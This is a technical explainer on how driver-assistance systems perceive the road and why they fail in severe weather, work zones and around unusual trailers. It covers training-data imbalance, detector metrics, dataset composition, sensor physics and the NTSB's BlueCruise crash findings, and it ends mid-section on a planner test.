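# Failures of driver-assistance AI in severe weather, in work zones and around unusual trailers

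## How driver assistance perceives the road, and what counts as an unfamiliar condition

A driver-assistance system steers a car and controls its speed at the same time, while a human driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. Most versions keep the car centred in its lane and hold a set distance behind the vehicle ahead. Millions of vehicles have one, according to *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, a page from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator.

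Driver-assistance systems use models that turn camera images, often together with radar, into steering and braking. The models learned from recorded driving, most of it in decent weather, on permanent road layouts, among ordinary cars and lorries. Fog, low sun, a flooded road, a temporary lane through roadworks or an oddly shaped trailer can each make such a model fail, though for different reasons. Some failures that look like gaps in the training data are instead caused by the sensors or by an engineer's deliberate choice.

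### What Level 2 asks of the driver

The regulator's scale of automation comes from the engineering standards body SAE International, whose *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels, 0 to 5, by who does which part of the driving. At Level 1 the system controls either steering or speed. Driver assistance in the sense above is Level 2, where the system controls both but the human still has to notice and react to hazards such as a stopped car or a child at the kerb. From Level 3 upwards the system also detects hazards and responds to them. A Level 3 system may call on a human to resume driving, whereas a Level 4 system can bring the car to a safe state without one, though only within set operating conditions. Level 5 has no such limits. Waymo's driverless robotaxis are Level 4, and nobody inside is responsible for supervising them. Automatic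 emergency braking, which brakes when a collision looks imminent and the driver has not reacted enough, is outside the scale because it acts only for a moment.

The Level 2 driver has to catch whatever the system misses, possibly with no warning. SAE International states that some events are beyond what a Level 2 feature can recognise or respond to. The system's listed duties at this level are to steer and control speed, and to disengage as soon as the driver asks. They do not include alerting the driver to a problem. The roles depend on the system's design rather than on anyone's behaviour, so a driver absorbed in a phone still counts as the driver.

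Newer products do more while remaining at Level 2. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes cars in which the driver enters a destination and the system handles lanes, junctions and braking for the whole trip, under constant human supervision. The industry calls this "L2++", a label that is not part of SAE's scale. King (2026) reviewed one such system in November, in *Mercedes-Benz's Point-To-Point Assisted Driving System Is Tomorrow's Co-Pilot In Training*, and its driver also remains responsible.

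### One camera frame, from windscreen to wheels

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport crashes in the United States, examined Ford's driver-assistance system, BlueCruise, after two fatal collisions in 2024. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) lists the system's equipment on the Mustang Mach-E as a forward camera at the top of the windscreen, five radar units, a detailed stored map and a second camera aimed at the driver's face. Carmakers divide the software in different ways, but the classical order, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez, is sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control.

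In the sensing stage, the camera turns light into a grid of pixel values, and the radar measures the distance and speed of whatever reflects its signal. In the perception stage, a neural network traces the lane lines and draws a box around each object it detects, with a class ("car", "truck") and a confidence score. The software then compares these boxes with the radar returns, a step known as fusion. In the prediction stage, it projects each object's movement a few seconds ahead. In the planning stage, it picks a path and speed that stay clear of those projections, and in the control stage, it converts the path into commands for steering, throttle and brakes.

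An error in perception carries through to prediction and planning. If perception produces no box for a pale trailer against a bright sky, prediction has no object to project and planning treats the lane as free. A car can also fail to brake for something its sensors did detect. Ford's BlueCruise relies on adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and following distance. Above 65 mph, the cruise control is designed not to slow for a stationary vehicle, meaning one the sensors have never registered as moving. Ford chose this design to avoid false alarms. At long range, a sign, overpass or bridge abutment can look like a stopped car, and braking hard for no reason endangers the traffic behind. Ford's emergency braking works at higher speeds, but it requires high confidence from the camera and radar combined.

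Both 2024 crashes fell into this gap. The cars were travelling at 74.7 and 72.4 mph at night when they hit stationary vehicles, and three people died. Neither car recorded any braking or steering by the driver or the system before impact. The NTSB found that the probable cause of each crash was the driver's failure to respond, due to distraction in San Antonio and to impairment and probable distraction in Philadelphia. The evidence also supports sensor limits and a deliberate design choice as underlying factors, but it gives no particular reason to blame the training data. It also shows how much a Level 2 system can depend on its driver. The owner's manual warned that the cruise control was not a collision-avoidance system, but did not mention the 65 mph threshold.

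Newer designs replace much of the chain with a single network trained to turn images into a driving path or directly into steering and acceleration. Tesla switched to this design in 2024 with version 12 of Full Self-Driving, which in customers' cars is driver assistance despite its name. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, such a network usually learns first to imitate human drivers in recorded footage and is then rewarded for safe outcomes in rarer situations, many of them simulated.

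"End-to-end", the usual name for this approach, is a loose term. Some methods map an image, a few measurements and a command such as "turn left" directly to an action; *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) gives an example. Others keep internal parts for detection or forecasting. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of the field, therefore defines the approach by its goal of training every part towards the final driving behaviour. The difference matters in a crash investigation because an engineer can check whether perception in the classical chain produced a box for the trailer, but a network that maps images directly to actions may not produce one.

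Nebot and Berrio Perez expect single networks to handle rare situations better, because large fleets supply them with far more varied driving data. They base this on early operational evidence and concede that the imitation phase of training works poorly where there are few or no examples.

### The declared domain and the learned one

Any driver-assistance system has two limits that people often confuse. The first is its operating domain (in standards, the operational design domain), a written description of the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the maker designed the system to work. The standard ISO 34503 organizes these conditions in a hierarchy, from general categories down to particular features, and *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (2026) builds on part of it to describe driving scenes. The domain for hands-free BlueCruise is a set of mapped motorways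 that Ford calls Blue Zones, with visible markings on both sides of the lane.

The other boundary is the training distribution, which is the range of situations the model learned from and how often each occurred. Nobody writes this one down in full, because it consists of whatever the recordings contain. An input is out-of-distribution if it is rare in the training data, absent from it or systematically different from it. According to *Online Out-of-Domain Detection for Automated Driving* (2023), a network is likely to be fairly accurate on data from its own distribution and is usually much less accurate on other data.

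Makers try to match their data to the operating domain. In *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023), an interview study, one engineer described sorting camera data by the terms of the operating domain to find what was missing. Another said some of the data a domain requires is very difficult to collect. Some conditions in the domain therefore remain missing from the data, and the data also includes some conditions outside the domain.

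*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses a traffic-sign detector for European roads to show how a condition can be inside the operating domain but unfamiliar to the model. A rare European sign is inside the domain because the car is meant to drive where that sign stands, but the model may never have learned it if it appears in only a few training images. A Chinese sign would be outside the domain altogether. Work zones can produce the same mismatch. Roadworks alone do not switch off hands-free BlueCruise, although closed or narrowed lanes usually do. A stretch with cones on the shoulder and a lower speed limit is therefore inside the domain, even if the training data included few like it.

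For the reverse, picture the same Ford on a motorway that nobody has mapped to the required detail. The paint is fresh, the sky is clear, the traffic ordinary. To the camera this is about as familiar as driving gets, but the road lies outside the hands-free domain. (Whether the software then refuses to engage is a separate matter: SAE's scale requires Level 3 and 4 systems to enforce their domain and leaves Level 2 makers free.)

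A model does not always misclassify out-of-distribution inputs. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) gradually brightened a standard set of small photographs, and an image classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7 per cent to 80.4, then 55.2, then 37.9. The pictures were plainly altered by the time accuracy reached 80.4 per cent, yet the model still classified four out of five correctly. The researchers found no principled way to decide when the images stopped belonging to the training distribution. They also stress that a model can make errors on inputs that closely resemble its training data. Hodge and colleagues trace some of these errors to the training process, where engineers tune a model for the best overall score and it fails to learn one particular sign. A failure in a rare condition is therefore a reason to suspect the training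 data, but it takes further evidence to show that the data caused the failure.

### Signal, meaning, shape

Bad weather changes the images that a driver-assistance camera records. Hodge and colleagues define a covariate shift as a change in *p*(*x*), the distribution of input images, while *p*(*y*|*x*), the relationship between an image and its correct label, stays the same. The causes they list include a blurred camera, more rain or fog than the designers anticipated, and the use at night of a model trained on daytime images. Fog, for example, changes how a lorry looks, but the correct label is still "lorry". If a faint outline remains visible, a model trained on more foggy images might detect the lorry. If the fog is thick enough to erase the outline, the problem is a sensor limit, and more training on camera images will not help.

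A work zone can be unfamiliar even when the camera image is sharp and every object in it is familiar, because road markings may no longer have their usual meaning. The only open lane may run over a double yellow line that drivers must normally never cross, while the stored map still shows the old road. *Dash2Sim* (Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues, 2026) provides unusually clean evidence that this problem is separate from camera error. The researchers rebuilt work zones in 17 US cities from dashcam videos and tested several planning programs in simulation. Each program received the positions of surrounding vehicles and a map directly, so its own camera errors could not explain the results. Three planners trained on ordinary driving logs scored between 17.7 and 32.7 out of 100, one that followed hand-written rules scored 53.0, and a hybrid of rules and learning scored 57.5. All of them did better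 when the scoring let them use any mapped lane instead of only the route the human driver had taken. Limited training data probably explains part of the learned planners' deficit, but it cannot explain the rule-based planner's poor score, which Ghosh and colleagues suspect came from following the centre of the mapped lane.

Some trailers have unfamiliar shapes. Guérin and colleagues use "novelty" to mean an input whose true class is not among those the model can output, so any class it gives will be wrong. A boat on a trailer may be novel in this sense to a detector that can output only "car", "truck" and "bus". A low, empty flatbed is more likely a rare example of a class the detector has.

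Hitching a trailer to one's own car causes a different problem, which arises in planning and control. The view ahead stays the same and perception may work flawlessly, but the vehicle is now longer and heavier, it pivots at the hitch, and its rear sensors face the trailer. A path that suited the car alone can put the trailer's wheels over the kerb.

### Scoring a detector

Most research on these failures uses a few standard scores to report how well a detector finds objects. Suppose five vehicles are in view and the detector outputs four boxes. Three boxes fit real vehicles, the fourth surrounds a shadow, and two vehicles have no box.

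- Precision, the share of detections that are right, is 3/4 = 0.75.
- Recall, the share of real vehicles that the detector found, is 3/5 = 0.60.
- F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) = 0.67.

Average precision (AP) also takes the confidence scores into account. If the four boxes are ranked from most to least confident and the shadow comes third, precision is 1/1 at the first real vehicle, 2/2 at the second and 3/4 at the third. The two missed vehicles count as zero, so AP is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 0.55. AP figures from different benchmarks are hard to compare because benchmarks differ in how closely a box must fit the vehicle and in how they calculate the average.

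The ranking also shows a trade-off between precision and recall. If the car acts only on the two boxes with the highest confidence, precision rises to 1.0 but recall drops to 0.40. Ford made a similar trade when it required high confidence before emergency braking, accepting more missed vehicles in exchange for fewer false alarms.

None of these scores shows which vehicles the detector missed. If the two vehicles without boxes were both flatbed trailers, recall for trailers is zero, even though overall recall is 0.60. In a larger test with 1,000 cars and five trailers, a detector that finds every car but no trailers still has an overall recall of 99.5 per cent.

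## Why imbalanced training data leaves gaps

A model learns by reducing its average error over the frames in its training data, so driving conditions that rarely appear there have little influence on what it learns. Controlled tests suggest that this explains part of the accuracy lost in unusual conditions, but probably not most of it.

### A loss that counts frames

Training reduces a quantity called the loss, which measures how wrong the model's outputs are. Suppose an engineer sorts the training frames into *k* conditions, such as dry daylight, snow and work zones. If p₁ is the share of frames in the first condition and L₁ is the model's average loss on those frames, the total loss is

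L = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + … + pₖLₖ.

At each step, training works out the gradient, which shows how the loss would change if each of the model's parameters changed slightly, and then adjusts the parameters to bring the loss down. The gradient is a weighted sum with the same weights:

∇L = p₁∇L₁ + p₂∇L₂ + … + pₖ∇Lₖ.

A condition that fills 1 per cent of the frames has its influence on each adjustment multiplied by 0.01.

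If a model makes errors on 1 per cent of common frames, which are 99 per cent of the data, and on 40 per cent of rare frames, such as those showing snow, its average error is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 40 = 1.39 per cent, which looks excellent. A change to the parameters that halved the error on rare frames to 20 per cent, but raised the error on common frames to 1.25 per cent, would increase the average to 1.44 per cent. Training that minimises average error would therefore favour the original parameters, even though most drivers in snow would prefer the change.

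Training still responds to a condition with a low weight. In this example the rare frames produce 0.40 of the 1.39 points, or 29 per cent of all errors, so fixing them would help a good deal. A large network may also be able to improve on both kinds of frame at once. The weighting matters most when two conditions need conflicting parameter settings, or when training stops before the slower improvements occur.

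Having too few examples of a condition is a separate problem from those examples being a small share of the training data. A network can memorise a few dozen foggy frames, bring its loss on them close to zero and still fail on new foggy scenes. Weighting those frames more heavily would not make them more varied.

Unless engineers change them, the weights also depend on how often a situation occurs, not on how much harm an error could cause. A missed trailer at motorway speed and a missed car in a parking bay then each count as one error. *HERMES* (Tang, You and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a driving model that reasons about hazards, states that rare, safety-critical events account for most real accidents, but cites no data for this.

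### The curse of rarity

Training usually estimates the gradient from a batch, often a few hundred frames drawn at random, rather than computing it over the whole dataset. *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (Becker, Weiss and Hübner, 2026) reports 130 foggy images among the 69,863 in the labelled training set of BDD100K, a public collection of American dashcam images. With batches of 256, about 62 per cent of batches would contain no foggy image. Most of the rest would contain only one, which might be untypical.

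Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, describe this problem mathematically. Safety-critical events are so rare, among so many possible combinations of weather, road and behaviour, that most of the data contain almost no information about them. Let ρ be the probability that a frame belongs to such an event. The usual method averages the gradients of all *n* frames in a batch. An alternative sets the gradients of ordinary frames to zero before averaging. Liu and Feng prove that, under two conditions, both methods give the right answer on average, but the variance of the usual method is at least 1/ρ times as large. Because variance is inversely proportional to *n*, for an event with a probability of one in a million, the usual method would need a batch at least a million times as large to match the alternative's variance.

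When an event is ten times rarer, the variance ratio is ten times larger. The paper calls this growth exponential only because it defines rarity as the number of powers of ten in 1/ρ.

The proof's two conditions limit how far it applies to a vehicle detector. The first condition is that ordinary frames contribute nothing to the gradient on average. This is plausible late in training, once the model handles ordinary traffic well, but not at the start, when it learns almost entirely from ordinary frames. The second is that the size of a frame's gradient does not depend on whether the frame is rare. Liu and Feng expect this to hold mainly at the start, when the parameters are still random. Later, the rare frames with large errors tend to have larger gradients, which partly offsets their small number. Liu and Feng say that neither condition has to hold strictly in practice. The direction of the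 result is convincing, but the factor of a million was not measured on a real system.

The curse of rarity concerns dangerous events, which are much rarer than unusual conditions. BDD100K has about 290 clear images for each foggy one. Liu and Feng report that existing rebalancing methods usually cope with ratios below 1,000, whereas the ratio for safety-critical perception often exceeds a million. Fog alone is therefore an ordinary case of imbalance. A stopped lorry appearing out of fog at the wrong moment is closer to the kind of event Liu and Feng mean, and most foggy frames show nothing like it. Runs of errors are even rarer. A detector that misclassifies an object in one frame may do no harm, but the same mistake over many consecutive frames can cause a crash.

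Collecting only crashes would not solve this problem. In an earlier version of the argument, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2022) point out that a model also needs near misses to learn which actions avoided a collision. Even a crash recording may be mostly uneventful driving.

### Coincidences, and what another mile adds

Combinations of conditions quickly become rarer as more conditions are added. Suppose snow appears in 1 per cent of frames, work zones in 2 per cent and a trailer turned across the lane in 0.5 per cent. If the three were independent, they would coincide in one frame in a million (0.01 × 0.02 × 0.005). A thousand hours of recording would contain 3.6 seconds of the combination. If each encounter lasted 20 seconds, a fleet would meet one about every 5,600 hours of recording.

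Real conditions are not always independent. Road crews may postpone work when snow is forecast, which would make the combination rarer, but a trailer is also likely to swing round in a slippery, narrowed lane. The image counts in BDD100K differ from what independence predicts in both directions. Night images make up 40 per cent of the training set, so if weather and time of day were independent, there would be about 2,030 rainy night images and 2,220 snowy ones. There are actually 2,208 and 2,249. There would also be about 3,510 overcast night images, but there are 72, presumably because the labellers could not see clouds in the dark. One in a million is a fair illustration, but the true rate could be many times higher or lower.

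More driving leaves the proportions the same. At the shares above, another thousand hours of randomly chosen driving would add 10 hours of snow, 20 of work zones and 5 of turned trailers, and the rest would be scenes the model already handles. The extra rare examples help, but each one takes as much driving to collect as before, while each additional common scene is less useful. Crashes are the extreme case. Liu and Feng estimated in 2022 that a fleet as safe as human drivers would travel about 100 million miles, on average, per fatality. As a system becomes safer, its remaining failures take more driving to collect.

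Ghosh and colleagues tested learned planners trained on a million scenarios from ordinary driving logs, and none reached half the maximum score in work zones. They attribute the shortage of work-zone recordings to the expense of running fleets of sensor-equipped vehicles, which is why they turned to dashcam videos.

### Shortcuts and misplaced confidence

A model trained on few examples of a condition still produces an output when that condition occurs. It relies on whatever worked in the common frames, which may be a shortcut, a feature that happens to accompany the right answer in the training data but isn't part of it. For example, a vehicle in sunshine has a dark shadow beneath it. If the shadow correctly identifies vehicles in 99 of every 100 training frames, a detector that relies on it incurs very little training loss, because the loss weights conditions by how often they appear. Under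 a flat grey sky the shadow fades, and the detector may miss a vehicle in plain view.

In *Identifying Rare Failure Modes in Autonomous Vehicle Perception Systems*, Zarei, Jutras and colleagues (2025) tested whether a detector depends on a vehicle's surroundings. They kept the vehicle's pixels unchanged and used an image generator to paint new scenes around it with fog, snow, night or glare, steering the generator towards scenes that would confuse the detector. The detector missed the vehicle, gave it the wrong class or reported objects that were not there in 6.58 per cent of the generated pictures, which would correspond to five of the 76 car pictures they scored. Because the vehicle had not changed, the surroundings must have caused these errors.

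The experiment shows that such dependence exists but not how common it is on the road. The generator searched for failures, yet the detector's average confidence in the car was still 0.91. The pictures are also unrealistic, because real fog would have faded the car along with the road. Keeping the car clear helps in studying shortcuts because it rules out lost visibility as an explanation, but it makes the pictures a poor guide to performance in real fog.

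Errors of this kind are more dangerous when the model assigns them high confidence. A classifier computes a score for each class and converts the scores into confidences. With two classes whose scores differ by *g*, the confidence in the higher one is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵍ), which is 0.88 when *g* is 2 and 0.99995 when *g* is 10. Training adjusts *g* only on the training frames. On other images *g* can take any value, and in many common networks it keeps growing as the input moves further from the training data, so that confidence approaches certainty. Pixel values have a maximum, so real images can't move infinitely far from the data, but nothing guarantees that a strange image will get low confidence. The calculation also compares only the classes the model has, so a boat on a trailer may be classified as a truck with high confidence simply because it looks even less like a car.

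Detectors can also make the opposite error and give a real object too little confidence. Becker and colleagues ran a small person detector on images degraded with noise, blur, simulated weather and other effects. The best confidence threshold, judged by F1, was about 0.27 on clean images but about 0.05 on heavily pixelated ones, because the scores for real people had fallen. With the threshold left at its clean-image value, the detector reported that nobody was there, which to a driver would look the same as a confident mistake.

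### What the public datasets contain

Three public datasets have shaped much of the research on driving perception. *BDD100K* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) uses videos that tens of thousands of drivers uploaded, mainly from New York and the San Francisco Bay Area. *nuScenes* (2019) describes recordings from two cars in Boston and Singapore. *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2019) describes the composition of Waymo's dataset, which the company recorded with its own driverless fleet in San Francisco, Phoenix and Mountain View.

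| | BDD100K | nuScenes | Waymo Open (driverless fleet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of the counts | 69,863 training images | 850 training and validation scenes of 20 seconds | 798 training scenes of 20 seconds |
| Day | 36,728 (52.6%) | no separate count | 646 (81.0%) |
| Night | 27,971 (40.0%) | 99 (11.6%) | 79 (9.9%) |
| Dawn or dusk | 5,027 (7.2%) | no separate count | 73 (9.1%) |
| Rain | 5,070 (7.3%) | 165 (19.4%) | no count |
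| Snow | 5,549 (7.9%) | none | none |
| Fog | 130 (0.19%) | no count | no count |
| Roads | city 62.3%, highway 24.9%, residential 11.6% | urban, mostly intersections | urban and suburban |

The BDD100K figures are totals of the counts by Becker and colleagues. *DualCross* (2023), a study of how models transfer between conditions, provides the nuScenes scene counts. The information that nuScenes has no snow comes from a comparison in *Data and Knowledge for Overtaking Scenarios in Autonomous Driving* (2023).

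Percentages can make a condition look better covered than it is. The 99 night scenes in nuScenes amount to 33 minutes of driving. Researchers don't have enough foggy images even to test on properly. BDD100K's validation set has 13, and *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019) left fog out of its comparison of real weather because that was too few to be representative.

Object classes are more unevenly represented than weather conditions. BDD100K's tracking videos have 3.3 million labelled boxes, of which 2.6 million are cars, 177,000 trucks, 67,000 buses and 1,900 trains. In nuScenes, the most common class has about 10,000 times as many labels as the rarest. Box counts also overstate variety because the same object appears in many frames. Waymo's data from lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, contain 67,000 cyclist labels but only 620 tracked cyclists, compared with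 60,000 tracked vehicles. Neither BDD100K's box labels nor Waymo's have a class for trailers, so the published totals don't show how many trailers either dataset contains.

### What the imbalance costs in accuracy

Yu and colleagues ran a controlled test that separates the effect of having too few night images from the difficulty of the images themselves. They trained the same detector on three sets of 30,000 images: one taken by day, one taken at other times, and a random mixture. They then tested each version on daytime and non-daytime images.

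| Training images | AP by day | AP at other times |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 daytime | 30.6 | 23.6 |
| 30,000 non-daytime | 25.9 | 25.3 |
| 30,000 random | 29.5 | 26.0 |

The detector trained on daytime images lost 7.0 points of average precision when tested on non-daytime images. Replacing all its training images with non-daytime ones recovered 1.7 points, and using the random mixture recovered 2.4. This suggests that a lack of suitable training images explains roughly a quarter to a third of the drop. The rest could come from noisier, darker images, from differences in content between the two test sets, or from a need for many more training examples in the dark than in daylight. The estimate is rough because it rests on one detector from 2018 and one dataset.

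Training on the mixture also gave better results outside daylight than training only on non-daytime images. A detector evidently learns something from daytime images that remains useful at night.

In a parallel test by road type, a detector trained on 30,000 city images scored 26.5 on images from outside cities, while one trained on 30,000 other images from outside cities scored 24.3 on the same test. Frequency alone would not predict this result. A likely reason is that city images contain more examples to learn from, even when the number of images is the same. In the part of BDD100K that Becker and colleagues used for training, daytime city images show an average of 2.9 people each, and daytime highway images show 0.3.

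A network's accuracy on a class is only loosely related to how often that class appears in the training data. When Yu and colleagues trained a network to label every pixel, the overlap between its output and the correct answer was 90.2 per cent for cars and zero for trains, as expected from the imbalance. But the overlap was 68.3 per cent for buses and 50.5 per cent for trucks, although the tracking videos contain far fewer buses than trucks. Trucks may need more examples because the class covers everything from pickups to tankers, while buses look much alike.

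More recent work by Becker and colleagues suggests that rare conditions also differ in how much they disturb a detector. They ran a detector trained on general photographs on BDD100K, without retraining it, and measured how far its recall, precision and false alarms for vehicles shifted from their clear-day values. Two samples from the same condition differed by up to 0.44 on their scale. Night images were 1.77 to 2.36 away from clear daytime ones, but daytime images with overcast skies, rain or snow were only 0.41 to 0.50 away, which is close to chance variation. The dataset's weather labels do not record intensity, so light rain probably dilutes the effect of downpours. Still, the result suggests that uncommon weather does not necessarily defeat a detector.

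### Do commercial models learn mainly from daytime highways?

Sunny highway driving makes up a minority of the public datasets, though people often explain failures in bad weather by saying that driver-assistance models learn mostly from it. Daytime highway images make up 12.7 per cent of BDD100K's training set, and the nuScenes cars averaged 16 km/h. Waymo's dataset is mostly daytime driving, but on city and suburban streets.

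Commercial training sets may be quite different, and there appears to be no public breakdown of one by weather, time of day and road type. Tesla has described a method called shadow mode, which finds rare events worth collecting by comparing what human drivers do with what the software would have done, but Liu and Feng note that the literature gives no details of it. Waymo runs a driverless service rather than driver assistance, and the data it selected for release to researchers does not show what its production models were trained on.

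Commercial models have probably been trained on relatively few snowy work zones, but the claim that they have been trained mainly on daytime highways is still a guess. A system that works only on motorways, such as Ford's hands-free BlueCruise, clearly needs motorway footage, and customers' cars will record most where customers drive most. However, makers choose which recordings to use. The nuScenes team cut 15 hours of driving to about five and a half by picking out construction sites, unusual objects and dangerous situations, and a carmaker with millions of hours can be far more selective. Even after that selection, nuScenes had a ratio of 10,000 to 1 between classes.

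If a model learned mostly from highways, its training data would include few pedestrians, which would leave a gap in addition to the one for poor weather. Nighttime highway images in BDD100K show about one person in every 11 frames.

### Telling a data gap from other causes

A failure in a rare condition can also come from the sensor, a threshold an engineer chose, or the planner's priorities. An investigator with access to the car's records and software can largely tell these causes apart.

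1. Check whether perception reported the object. If it did, with enough confidence to act on, the cause lies in a later rule or in planning.
2. If it reported the object with too little confidence, try other thresholds on the same recording and count the additional false alarms.
3. If it reported nothing, show the recorded frames to people. If they cannot find the object either, the camera probably did not capture it.
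4. If people can see the object, retrain one copy of the model with added frames from the rare condition and another with the same number of ordinary frames. A clearly larger improvement in the first copy, on new recordings of that condition, is evidence of a data gap.

Crash investigators outside the company can rarely do the fourth check, because they lack the training data and the means to retrain the model. Some end-to-end networks do not output the objects they detect, which rules out the first two checks as well.

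The nuScenes results show that the choice of sensor can matter greatly even when the training data come from the same place. A leading lidar detector scored 68.4 AP on cars and 1.1 on bicycles, while a leading camera detector scored 47.8 and 24.5. The rarity of bicycles cannot by itself explain a reversal that large. Bicycles are thin and reflect few laser pulses, so lidar records little data about them. The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the sensor, because the camera model's developers had shown it rare classes more often during training.

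The threshold also affects how many people a detector misses. When Becker and colleagues adapted their person detector's threshold to each degraded image, recall rose from 0.512 to 0.566 without any retraining. The detector had already been producing boxes for those additional people, but a fixed threshold had discarded them. Precision fell from 0.888 to 0.799 and false alarms per image more than doubled, which is the kind of problem that led Ford to require high confidence before emergency braking. Adapting the threshold also slightly worsened results in simulated fog, and it raised F1 for vehicles by only 0.005 on BDD100K's real images.

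Differences in planning priorities are easiest to see when planners have perfect perception and the same training data, as did the three learned planners that Ghosh and colleagues tested. In simulated work zones where the other traffic did not react, one collided in 51.8 per cent of runs, another in 10.5 per cent and the third in 4.3 per cent. The planner with the fewest collisions also had the lowest overall score, because it made little progress along the road. A shortage of work zones in the training data may well have hurt all three, but it cannot explain why one collided so often and another made so little progress.

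## Severe weather: degraded sensors and misjudged hazards

Bad weather degrades a car's sensor data, and wet or snowy roads lengthen its stopping distance. Even when a system detects floodwater, it can make the wrong decision about it.

### Fog and the loss of contrast

Fog droplets deflect some of the light travelling from a lorry to the camera. They also deflect daylight towards the camera, which lays a grey veil over the scene. The usual model of a pixel's brightness in fog is

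I = J t + A(1 − t), with t = exp(−bd).

Here J is the brightness the object would have in clear air, A is the brightness of the fog and d is the distance in metres. The coefficient b measures how strongly each metre of fog scatters light, and t is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera. Fog adds the same amount of light to the images of two objects at the same distance, so the difference in their brightness is multiplied by t.

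Meteorologists often define visibility as the distance at which 5 per cent of an object's contrast remains. Contrast falls with distance x as exp(−bx), and exp(−3) is about 0.05, so b is about 3 divided by the visibility. When visibility is 150 m, b is about 0.02 per metre, and about 37 per cent of the contrast remains at 50 m and 14 per cent at 100 m.

Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 255, a dark lorry has a brightness of 40 in clear air and the bank behind it 120, while the fog has a brightness of 200. Seen through the fog at 100 m, the lorry appears at 178 and the bank at 189, so the gap between them shrinks from 80 levels to 11. A detector could still find that outline. If visibility drops to 50 m, the gap at 100 m is a fifth of one level, which is too small for an ordinary 8-bit image to record, so the sensor becomes the limit.

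Fog weakens lidar more than this calculation suggests, because the pulse crosses the fog twice. If the fog scatters the laser about as strongly as visible light, only exp(−4), or 1.8 per cent, of the pulse remains after the round trip to an object 100 m away. Droplets near the sensor also reflect some light, which can produce points where there is no object. Fog barely affects automotive radar, because its waves are about 4 mm long, hundreds of times the size of a typical fog droplet.

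### Rain, snow, glare and dirt

| | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | Drops on the glass distort the image; spray hides vehicles | Drops and spray return stray points; a wet road reflects pulses away | Loses some range in heavy rain |
| Snow | Flakes hide objects; settled snow covers lane paint | Flakes return stray points | Falling snow matters little; wet snow packed over the sensor can block it |
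| Low sun or headlights | Pixels reach their maximum; stray light veils the rest | Sunlight adds some noise | Unaffected |
| Dirt | Leaves a blurred or dark patch | Weakens or blocks part of the view | Thin dirt matters little; thick mud or ice can block it |

Heavy rain of 25 mm an hour absorbs and scatters a radar signal, weakening it by roughly 11 decibels per kilometre. Over the 200 m round trip to a car 100 m away, that removes about 40 per cent of the echo's power. Because an echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, the loss shortens the radar's range by only about 12 per cent.

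Glare can destroy information more abruptly than fog does. Once the pixels showing a pale trailer and the sky behind it all reach their maximum value, the trailer and sky look identical, and later processing cannot restore the difference. A shorter exposure keeps the bright area below the maximum but makes the shadows darker and noisier. A dirty windscreen worsens the glare from low sun because every speck scatters light across the image.

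Unlike fog, dirt affects near and far objects alike and stays in the same part of the image as the car moves, which makes it easier for software to identify. Uniform fog can look much like an empty grey road, with no feature that marks it as a fault.

These losses affect vehicle detection mainly by lowering confidence scores below the threshold. Most systems also link boxes from successive frames into a track and delete it only after a few missed frames. Once the track is deleted, adaptive cruise control may accelerate the car towards its set speed.

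In severe weather, distant lane markings fade from view first, so the software has to project the lane from a short stretch near the car. A half-degree error in the direction of that stretch shifts the projected lane by 0.87 m at 100 m. Shiny tar seams on wet roads and the edges of wheel tracks on snowy ones can also resemble painted lines.

### Stopping within the visible distance

At 75 mph a car covers 33.5 m every second. The distance it needs to stop is v × 1.5 + v²/(2a), where v is the speed, 1.5 seconds is the driver's reaction time and a is the deceleration. The table uses 7 m/s² for a dry road and 3 m/s² for snow. Its last column gives the car's speed when it reaches a stationary obstacle that the driver first noticed from 100 m away.

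| | Reaction | Braking | Total | Speed at an obstacle noticed at 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road | 50 m | 80 m | 130 m | 46 mph |
| Snow | 50 m | 187 m | 237 m | 64 mph |

To stop within 100 m, the driver could travel at no more than about 63 mph on the dry road and 45 mph on snow. Better detection and faster reactions would not remove the need to slow down. An automatic brake that responded in half a second would still need 204 m to stop the car from 75 mph on snow, because most of that distance comes from the tyres' lack of grip.

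The same figures show how early a warning has to come. At 75 mph, a car covers 130 m in 3.9 seconds and 237 m in 7.1 seconds. A driver who learns of a stopped car with less time than that cannot avoid it by braking alone, even if they react within 1.5 seconds. A driver who has been looking away will probably need more time.

### Tests in rain, snow and low visibility

The American Automobile Association tested driver aids in simulated rain in 2021. Its engineers fitted production cars with a nozzle that sprayed water on the windscreen across the camera's whole field of view. Cars relying on automatic emergency braking hit a stationary target car in 17 per cent of runs at 25 mph and 33 per cent at 35 mph. Cars with lane-keeping assistance left their lane in 69 per cent of runs. The spray affected visibility more than grip, so the braking results suggest that the camera's view of the target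 was the problem. The test cannot show whether a model trained on more rain data would have avoided these failures.

Those speeds were well below motorway speed, and the cars were 2020 models. More recently, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a research planner rather than a product in *Cognitive Dual-Process Planning for Autonomous Driving with Structured Scene Knowledge*. The planner uses a front camera image, the car's own motion and a navigation instruction to choose a sideways action (straight, left or right) and a speed action (keep, accelerate, decelerate or stop). Its choice counts as correct only if both actions match the reference.

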